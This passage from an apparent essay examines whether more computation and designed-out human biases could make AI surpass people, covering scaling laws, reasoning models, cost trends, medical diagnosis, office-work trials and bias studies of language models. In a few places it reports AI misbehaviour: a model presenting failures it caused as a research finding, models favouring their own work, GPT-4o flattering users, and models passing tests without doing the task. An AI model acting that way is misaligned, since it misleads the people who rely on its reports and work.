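A small cut in error can make a large difference to what a system can do. Suppose a job has 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step wrong 1% of the time will finish less than 1% of such jobs. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to about 8%, a twelvefold improvement. The example only illustrates the principle, because real workers notice and fix some of their mistakes, and a token prediction isn't a step in a job. But the principle explains how steady, small gains in prediction can turn into abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

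Computation can also go to waste. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making them too big for the amount of text they learned from. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as an earlier DeepMind model called Gopher, but read more than four times as much text. Training took about the same computation, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam on which Gopher scored 60%. They fitted the error with this formula:

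error = 1.69 + 406/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. For Chinchilla, the limited number of parameters adds about 0.08 and the limited text about 0.16, for a total of 1.94 (the parts are rounded). An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have an error of about 1.85. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, but the general conclusion still holds that using more hardware to train a bigger model soon stops helping unless the model also gets more data.

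### Bigger training runs and longer reasoning

Developers have since found another way to use computation, by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's models from early 2025 allow a rough comparison between this approach and building larger models. GPT-4.5, the company's largest model at the time, scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, up from 54% for the older GPT-4o. On the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, it scored 37%, up from 9%. Scale clearly helped, but o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, scored higher on both tests, with 80% and 87%.

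*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such training. The company gave a language model problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right. Over thousands of rounds, the model's reasoning grew longer and its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then had the model answer every problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7%. The additional 16 percentage points took 64 times as much computation at run time, and this method works only when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

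A better model can also need less reasoning. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

How much training scale has contributed since 2025 is harder to estimate, because companies seldom publish how much computation they used to train their newest models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. This was a record, and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The best models are therefore still improving, but the index can't separate the effect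 of more chips from that of better methods.

### The falling price of a given score

Prices are more informative about methods. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) examined how the lowest price of reaching a given score changed over three years on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

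Prices fell fastest for scores that models had only just reached, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% after two years. Prices also fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). Some of the early drop may come from competition, if a company can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, added that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are subsidizing part of the decline.

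Even with those caveats, hardware can explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score, because the price of computing itself fell about six times more slowly, according to Roodman and Bye. Most of the rest must come from better models and better software for running them. A given amount of hardware therefore doesn't provide a fixed amount of intelligence. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the same score costs 1/169 as much after two years.

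Better methods also depend on hardware, so they weaken premise 3 less than they might seem to. AI companies find out which methods work by running experiments, which use far more computation than final training runs. A laboratory with few chips can copy good ideas once they are public, but it will have trouble testing many of its own.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Premise 3 leads to step 5 only if the improvement continues past human ability, but benchmarks mostly compare models with one another. The most striking evidence of improvement past human ability comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open since 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard approximation.

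Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day and confirmed that every step was valid. Few people had expected it. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

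The proof was joint work, so it is hard to say what the machine could have done alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion towards the end of the argument. A person may also have proved the hypothesis without AI. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, a 20-watt brain solved the same problem independently, and in a form that people can read. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his own proof, but that it passed 250,000 pages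 and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The proof is therefore a less clear-cut test of human against machine ability than the headlines suggest, though a system that can supply a crucial idea for the most famous problem in mathematics is plainly working at the level of the best people. It is weaker evidence about hardware, because it is a single result rather than a comparison of the same system with more and less computation. Williams also says the ability might not carry over to less abstract work, so a model that could solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

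### Diagnosing patients and doing office work

AI has also done well in medicine, which is less tidy than mathematics. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations and used them to compare physicians with the company's system MAI-DxO. Each case began with a little information, and the physician or the system had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right 85.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for the physicians.

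These figures exaggerate the difference. Journals publish such cases because they are unusual. A doctor who met one would normally look things up and call in a specialist, but the physicians in the study had to work without reference materials or colleagues. The study also measures only diagnosis, which leaves out much of what a doctor does, such as examining a frightened patient or noticing something the patient hasn't mentioned.

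MAI-DxO has a language model play several doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses and challenging them. OpenAI's o3 was right in about 79% of the cases by itself and in 85.5% when it played this panel. The extra discussion uses more computation, but MAI-DxO owes part of its success to dividing the work well.

Epoch AI got much weaker results when it tried to automate its own jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against a list of what they would expect from an employee, and 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

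Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

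In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

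A model that scores 82% may be able to do less than 82% of the job, because the items it misses may be the hard ones and someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. On the other hand, no model passed any task partly because Epoch AI drops tasks from the test once models master them. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

### Many kinds of intelligence

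These uneven results support Kelly's main objection, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence isn't a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it more intelligent than us. Kelly thinks minds differ in kind and every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

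AI models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's overall index, but they finished 17 points apart when they attempted Epoch AI's own work.

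Minds can still be compared even if intelligence has many dimensions. A mind that does better than another at every task anyone cares about is superior. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success across a wide range of environments, so a mind can be ahead overall while doing worse in some of them. Kelly's trade-offs also apply mostly when resources are fixed. A person has one brain and must decide what to practise, but a data centre can run a separate specialised system for every task.

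Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, since every other physical quantity seems to have a limit. Intelligence may have one too, but that gives no reason to expect the limit to be at the level of humans, who were still evolving quite recently. Chess programs also surpassed the best human players long ago. Kelly's objection is most useful as a warning against assuming that more hardware will improve every ability at once.

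### What people owe to their culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success differently in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that people do clever things mainly because they copy what earlier generations worked out. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where Inuit families lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to build snow houses or hunt the local animals and, despite their intelligence, couldn't work it out in time.

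*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, applies Henrich's argument to AI. Generations of capable Romans did arithmetic with clumsy numerals and never invented the system that children now learn at school. The essay concludes that an individual chimpanzee is about as intelligent as an individual human, and that people pull ahead because evolution made them tireless imitators. If so, bigger brains don't explain human achievement, and bigger data centres alone may not reproduce it.

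Esther Herrmann and colleagues found some support for this in 2007, when they gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities, and cause and effect, and far better at learning from other people. But two-year-olds still have much of their development ahead, and chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to talk. The essay itself accepts that human brains have evolved to absorb culture. Culture and brainpower seem to depend on each other, as data and parameters do in Chinchilla's formula.

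The argument is much weaker for machines, because language models start with a large part of humanity's written culture. They can also build on it together, since developers can pass what one instance discovers to all the others. Models lack knowledge that nobody wrote down, which may be one reason they struggle with the unstated standards of a particular workplace.

*Limits to Learning* challenges the belief in raw intelligence with a choice between having every research paper of the next fifty years now and having an IQ of 200. Many scientists would surely take the papers. But producing those papers takes both thinking and experiments. A company that could run a million capable AI instances would supply much of the thinking, though the experiments would still take time.

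### Learning from less

People also learn from far less language than models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on a child-sized amount of language. Qwen 3, the model family whose energy use Chung and colleagues measured, learned from about 36 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is about 180,000 times as much. Adding chips may not bring models to human judgement if good text runs out first.

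The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A child also learns by seeing, touching and asking questions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The models also learn a wider range of things, since no child knows organic chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages after 100 million words. But the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it, and people do seem to learn more from each example.

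That advantage may be shrinking. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports on a test in which models play a board game ten times and try to improve. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to get substantially better with practice, and they gain almost as much as people do. The test is narrow because it uses only one board game, but it measures learning from practice, which the models were supposed to be bad at.

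Hardware can also generate training data. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days by playing against itself. *Limits to Learning* calls this a special case, since the rules of Go let a computer generate unlimited games and score every one correctly. Mathematics now looks like another such case, because a proof-checker can mark any number of attempts without a human teacher. A company with more chips can therefore give its models more practice. No program can mark a research plan or a magazine layout as reliably. This would explain much of the pattern in the results above, in which AI supplies ideas for the Riemann hypothesis but fails at a think tank's routine work.

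### Outcomes nobody can predict

More data or computation may not help much with some tasks. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are few real-world tasks at which machines could outperform people by as much as they do in chess. In many other tasks, much of the error comes from chance, and skilled people already perform almost as well as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple tools.

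The best evidence for limits of this kind comes from a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The most sophisticated models predicted poorly, only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts.

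But it's difficult to tell a true limit from a lack of information. The teams knew nothing about a teacher who would later take an interest in a child, and more hardware couldn't have given them that information. Weather forecasters faced what looked like the same problem, but they have kept improving by about a day per decade, through better measurements, better models and vastly more computation. A six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years before. Chaos probably still prevents any mind from making detailed forecasts more than a couple of weeks ahead.

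Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for predicting elections and the lives of individual children, where small accidents matter and nobody can rerun events. It doesn't apply to proving theorems or diagnosing patients, where the answer already exists. Even in forecasting, a machine might not need to be much more accurate than its rivals. A trader who is right 52% of the time, against rivals' 50%, can become very rich by making enough trades.

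## Which human thinking errors could be designed out

Premise 4, that engineers could remove many human errors, is strongest if those errors serve no purpose. Some seem to serve none, but others come from methods that save time or even improve accuracy, so removing those errors could make a mind worse.

### Five causes of error

People can think about very little at once. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested, as a rough estimate, that short-term memory holds seven chunks, where a chunk is any group of items that a person remembers as one. Someone who notices FBI, CIA and USA in the letters FBICIAUSA can remember them as three chunks instead of nine separate letters. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four, using evidence from situations in which people can't combine items into larger chunks. Psychologists still disagree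 about how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains.

Other errors come from mental shortcuts. The best-tested example is anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their estimates towards it. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and people who had seen 65 gave 45%. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. With an effect that size, about 80% of people who see a high number give a higher estimate than the average person who sees a low one. The effect is weak or absent when people happen to see a number but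 don't compare anything to it. Anchoring also held up in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project that repeated tests of 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people and confirmed 10.

Motivated reasoning is thinking that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students negotiate over a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same evidence and could win money by correctly predicting what a judge would award. Students playing the injured plaintiff predicted about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant. When students learned their roles only after reading the evidence, the gap was about $7,000.

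People are also inconsistent. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and later repeated the questions without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, so part of each guess must have been random.

Finally, people get tired. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, the volunteers missed signals in an attention test about as often as people who had gone a night without sleep, but felt only slightly sleepy. Tiredness doesn't make every error worse, though. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an experiment in which grogginess didn't increase anchoring in people woken during the night.

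### How well training works on people

Teaching people about their biases helps a little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training improved scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average, so the typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. This may overstate the benefit, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of flawed methods, and journals may have published successes more readily than failures.

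*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* reports that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, while confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, hardly changed. Games that let students make a mistake and see it at once worked better than lectures.

It is much less clear whether the training lasts or helps outside the classroom. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after training. Just one tested behaviour in a realistic new setting. Students who had played a training game later worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the game. They were 19% less likely than untrained students to choose the inferior option.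 Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned a specific trick, checking for evidence against a hypothesis, rather than a better general way of thinking.

Researchers can't say much about whether training reduces anchoring, because they have no reliable way to measure how susceptible each person is. Röseler, Weber and colleagues reached that conclusion about the measurements from more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. Researchers can show that a group anchors, but they can't reliably tell which members anchor most or whether a particular person has improved.

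### Minds that engineers can edit

Sotala argues that a digital mind could do far better than a trained human because it could change the procedures that produce its errors. One of his examples is that people replace hard questions with easier ones. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer from how fast it has grown so far. They can correct for this by thinking carefully, but they have to remember to every time, whereas a digital mind could rewrite the shortcut once. An uploaded human would start with the usual biases and have to edit them out, while an AI built from scratch might never have them. Language models trained on human writing, however, have picked up some.

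Tiredness would be even easier to avoid. An upload could save a copy of itself when rested and motivated, work until it began to tire, then let the saved copy take over. Sotala also suggests that if evolution shaped human beliefs partly to win allies, a mind without that pressure could be "immensely more effective" at finding the truth.

Software can also forget completely, which a brain can't. Korteling and colleagues argue that anything a person learns becomes part of the brain's wiring and may affect later judgements, so telling people to ignore an anchor doesn't remove it. An operator could give the question to an instance of the digital mind that had never seen the anchor. The same method would work for the lawsuit, with an instance that didn't know which side it was on.

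Sotala proposes testing changes on many copies of a mind and keeping the ones that work. The advantage is that nobody needs to understand why a change works. But a mind that tests enough changes will find some that only appear to help. If it tries a million useless changes, and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck, about a thousand will pass. A second test with new questions would leave about one, so the problem is manageable where good tests are easy to run. It is much harder to manage for judgements that take decades to prove right or wrong.

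Editing a mind's motives is riskier than editing its arithmetic. The ability to remove biases also lets a mind add new ones. In one of Sotala's examples, an upload distressed by the thought of its friends dying gives itself the delusion that they will always be alive. It may then not want to undo the change, because it no longer believes anything is wrong.

### Why stopping early can be sensible

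An engineer would also have to know which errors are worth removing. Unless the facts are related in a way that simplifies the calculation, exact reasoning with probabilities means considering every combination of them, and each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. Three hundred facts have about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could go through them all, so every mind needs shortcuts. A commenter on an online version of Sotala's list of advantages pointed out that one chess program can beat another that examines more moves, if it is better at choosing which moves to examine.

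In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose to study human thinking as the best use of limited computation. Under this standard, called resource rationality, a mistake is a defect only if avoiding it would have been worth the extra thinking.

Anchoring is the most detailed example. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths et al., 2017) models an estimate as a series of small adjustments from the anchor. At each step, the mind proposes a nearby value at random. If the new value seems more plausible than the current one, the mind always moves to it. If it seems only half as plausible, the mind moves half the time. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters and the estimate reflects only what the person knows.

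Each step takes the same amount of time but removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining bias, so later steps remove less. Suppose the anchor is 40 points too high, each step removes a quarter of the remaining bias, and saving the time of one step is worth accepting 2 more points of error. The first step removes 10 points and the sixth removes 2.4, but the seventh would remove only 1.8, which is too little to justify the time. The best policy is to stop after six steps, with the estimate still about 7 points too high.

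If the penalty for each step is a quarter as large, the best policy is to take 11 steps and accept a bias of 1.7 points. In this example the remaining bias is always less than four times the penalty per step, so a machine that cut the penalty a millionfold could reduce the bias about a millionfold. It would still stop at some point, and more steps wouldn't correct any false beliefs it had about the subject.

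The model explains why people adjust less when they are drunk, hurried or distracted. It also suggests why paying people to be accurate reduces anchoring when they choose their own starting point, such as 100°C when estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, but usually not when an experimenter supplies a number. People tend to know less about the quantities in the second kind of experiment. Many values seem about equally plausible, so extra adjustments have no consistent direction and do little to improve the estimate.

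The model's success at matching old results is only moderate evidence for it, because Lieder adjusted two numbers in the model to fit each experiment. A better test is to change the penalties for time and errors and see whether people respond. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys did this in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whichever kind of anchor they had.

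Psychologists still dispute whether adjustment explains anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust their estimates in a single direction from an anchor, though this is a bigger problem for older theories than for Lieder's, which allows adjustment in both directions. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* supports insufficient adjustment. In that study, the anchor's effect grew almost in proportion to its distance, as Lieder's model predicts, but levelled off for the most distant anchors.

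Even if people adjust sensibly, it is odd to start from a number spun on a wheel of fortune. Lieder replies that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below a certain number has usually chosen that number for a reason. Starting from the number is therefore reasonable when people are honest, but it is costly when a salesman names a high price first. A machine could learn to tell these situations apart, but it would need a way to judge whom to trust.

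### Limits of time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) extends this reasoning to human intelligence as a whole. He sees its characteristic features as solutions to three limits that machines need not share.

A person has less than a million hours to learn everything they will ever know. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so people rely on strong assumptions to learn from a few. Language models can rely on weaker assumptions because they learn from far more words than any child hears.

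Limited computation makes people divide problems into smaller goals. Computers have found a way to solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, but the solutions fill a huge table. The fastest people take about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a booklet. Their method is worse if only the number of moves matters, but much better for someone who has to remember it.

People also can't copy what they know into another brain, as machines can, which is why they need language, teaching and written records.

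Removing a limit may remove the need for a habit that looks like a flaw. The habit is still useful wherever the limit applies, and machines still face some limits. Griffiths gives the examples of cosmology, where data are scarce, and software that has to learn a new user's preferences quickly. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, however much computation is available, so a machine would also have to rely on assumptions, and some of them would be wrong.

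### When a biased rule predicts better

In Lieder's account, a shortcut gives up accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that some shortcuts would be worth using even if thinking took no effort.

Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. If only one does, the person picks that city and ignores the other clues. Otherwise, they move on to the next clue. Across 20 sets of data, the rule used an average of 2.4 clues and predicted better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that used 7.7 clues and calculated a weight for each. On the city problem, it also beat a neural network, but only when tested on cities that had not been used to train either one.

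The explanation is that prediction errors have three sources:

total error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Bias here is how far a method's average answer is from the truth. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the part of the data that no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias, but it can fit chance variation in the sample as if it were a real pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures in London. More flexible curves matched the sample better, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best.

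A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose someone estimates a quantity whose true value is 10, using measurements with random errors that have a standard deviation of 6. They could report the mean of the measurements, which is unbiased, or average that mean with a prior guess of 8, which makes the estimate 1 too low on average.

With four measurements, the variance of the plain mean is 36/4 = 9, so its expected squared error is 9. Averaging the mean with a fixed number halves its random variation, which quarters the variance to 2.25. Adding the squared bias of 1 gives an expected squared error of 3.25, just over a third of that of the unbiased method. With 400 measurements, the variance of the plain mean is only 0.09. The biased rule has even less variance, but its squared bias is still 1, so its expected squared error is about 1.02.

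| Measurements | Plain mean | Equal average with the guess | Guess counted as four measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 27 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 1.02 | 0.089 |

The biased rule is better than the plain mean with fewer than 27 measurements and worse with more. It also needs a reasonably good guess. With a guess of 2 instead of 8, its error at four measurements would be 18.25, twice that of the plain mean.

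The last column shows how a better-designed mind could avoid the choice. The guess counts as four measurements, so it matters a great deal at first and hardly at all after 400. The equal average is wrong because it gives the guess the same weight however many measurements come in. A person who clings to a first impression after years of contrary evidence makes the same mistake.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) reached a similar conclusion about take-the-best. They showed that it is equivalent to a statistical method with infinitely strong prior assumptions, while ordinary regression has none. Methods in between, which gave some information less weight without discarding it, did best in all their simulations. This weakens Gigerenzer and Brighton's case for ignoring information, but confirms that a mind with little data needs some bias. Machines might do better than people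 here, because finding the right strength for each assumption takes computation that people may not have available.

### Which errors would remain

| Cause of error | Main remedy | What a finite mind would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Small capacity | More memory | A need to choose what to consider |
| Shortcuts | More computation and data | Early stopping and prior assumptions |
| Random inconsistency | Averaging more guesses | Deliberate randomness |
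| Fatigue | Hardware that doesn't tire | A rule for when to give up |
| Motivated reasoning | Different goals or incentives | Nothing that limited resources require |

A small working memory is mostly a defect. *Less is More* (2025) describes limited capacity as a design principle that pushes the brain towards simple solutions, and some research suggests that children learn language more easily because they can't take in whole sentences at first. But a machine with a large memory could choose to start with short sentences, whereas a person can't choose to hold a thousand facts in mind. Even a mind that could hold them all would still have to decide which connections to examine, because a thousand facts form almost 500,000 pairs.

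Inconsistency is easy to reduce by averaging several answers. Lieder cites evidence that people often answer as if they had drawn one value at random from the range they consider plausible. If their beliefs are sound, this doubles the expected squared error compared with reporting the average of that range. Averaging two draws makes the error 1.5 times the minimum, and averaging ten makes it 1.1 times. People may stop at one because drawing more takes time, but a machine could run ten instances at once. Averaging wouldn't correct a bias that all the instances shared, and identical copies share more biases than ten different people do. Some randomness is worth keeping, because a poker player who always bets the same way with the same cards is easy to beat.

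Machines don't need sleep, but they may benefit from boredom. Boredom leads people to leave hopeless problems for other work, and a mind without it could spend years looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Engineers who left it out would need to give the machine another way to judge when further effort isn't worthwhile.

Greater intelligence does little to reduce motivated reasoning. Sotala notes that overconfidence and hindsight bias are weaker in people with higher general intelligence, which suggests that limited computation contributes to them. But Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak (2013) found that the tendency to favour one's own side has little to do with intelligence. More intelligent people may just find better arguments for their side. The remedy is to change what the reasoner gains from its conclusions. An AI rewarded for pleasing its users could acquire the same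 fault however much computing power it had.

Premise 4 is therefore strongest for fatigue, inconsistency and motivated reasoning, which engineers could greatly reduce without losing much of use. For mental shortcuts, it supports only the weaker claim that machines could have better ones.

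## Thinking errors in current AI systems and attempts to remove them

Language models offer the best available test of premise 4, because engineers can retrain, copy and question them as often as they like. But engineers train them on human writing, so the models may start with many of the habits a designer would want to leave out.

### Where a model's errors come from

A language model learns to predict the next token from recurring patterns in its training text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that these patterns include human errors of judgement. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although both offer the same odds of survival. If that preference affects how people write, a model can learn it even though no sentence states it.

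In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell compares training on internet text to distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate the outputs of another. Since people wrote the text, he expects models to share human weaknesses, such as being open to flattery and bad at multiplication.

Later training can add new errors. Developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Developers also reward models for passing automatic tests, and a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task.

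### Anchoring and probability

Researchers have given language models tests from psychology for years. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found several human-like errors in GPT-3. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. Recent results depend heavily on the model and the type of question.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested anchoring with 50 factual questions. Each came with a number, supposedly from a random-number generator, that was 1.5 times too high or too low. On Jhang's index, 0 means that the number had no effect and 1 means that the answer moved as far as the number did. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.04 for the open model gpt-oss-120b. It was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered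 without reasoning first. The strong models may have been less affected partly because they could already answer the questions correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol could answer so many that Jhang dropped it from the formal test of anchoring.

Models can't recall a stored answer to a business judgement. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models from four families 30 scenarios requiring such judgements, five for each of six biases, in 12,350 trials. Anchors pulled the answers of every model, by an average of 16% of the length of the answer scale. The reported effect size of 1.89 standard deviations isn't directly comparable with the human average of 0.825, because it uses the spread among average scores for different models and scenarios, while the human figure uses the spread among individual answers. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether models anchor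 more than people do.

Models do much better when a problem reduces to arithmetic. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. A person who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of being ill. David Eddy reported in 1982 that most doctors answered about 75% to a similar question, because they neglected how rare the disease was. Jhang's six model set-ups made so few errors on such problems that there was no point in formally testing for the bias.

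Jhang also cites a 2026 comparison of GPT-5 with people on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8% of judgements, and people made it in 58.5%.

### Framing

Some models show almost no framing effects, while others show stronger ones than people do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, worded either as gains or as losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost the same way under both wordings. Conversational models, which answer without a long reasoning stage, changed their choices considerably more than people did.

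Ge and colleagues also compared every choice with that of an imaginary agent that always maximises its expected winnings. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the agent's at 0.86 or higher, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people, although the gambles were ones on which people tend not to maximise expected winnings. Among open models that came in several versions, only the versions trained in mathematical reasoning behaved like the agent.

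*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) also found the conversational models' problem when it asked six models to answer directly, without reasoning first, in 11,519 trials. A typical scenario offered a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Models chose the certain option less often when it was described as 400 deaths, with drops ranging from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). Four of the six models had a larger gap than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original 1981 experiment. The study also tested 198 students, whose gap was 19 points when they had read little or no additional information about the options. That comparison is loose because the students saw different topics under each wording and always saw the gains first.

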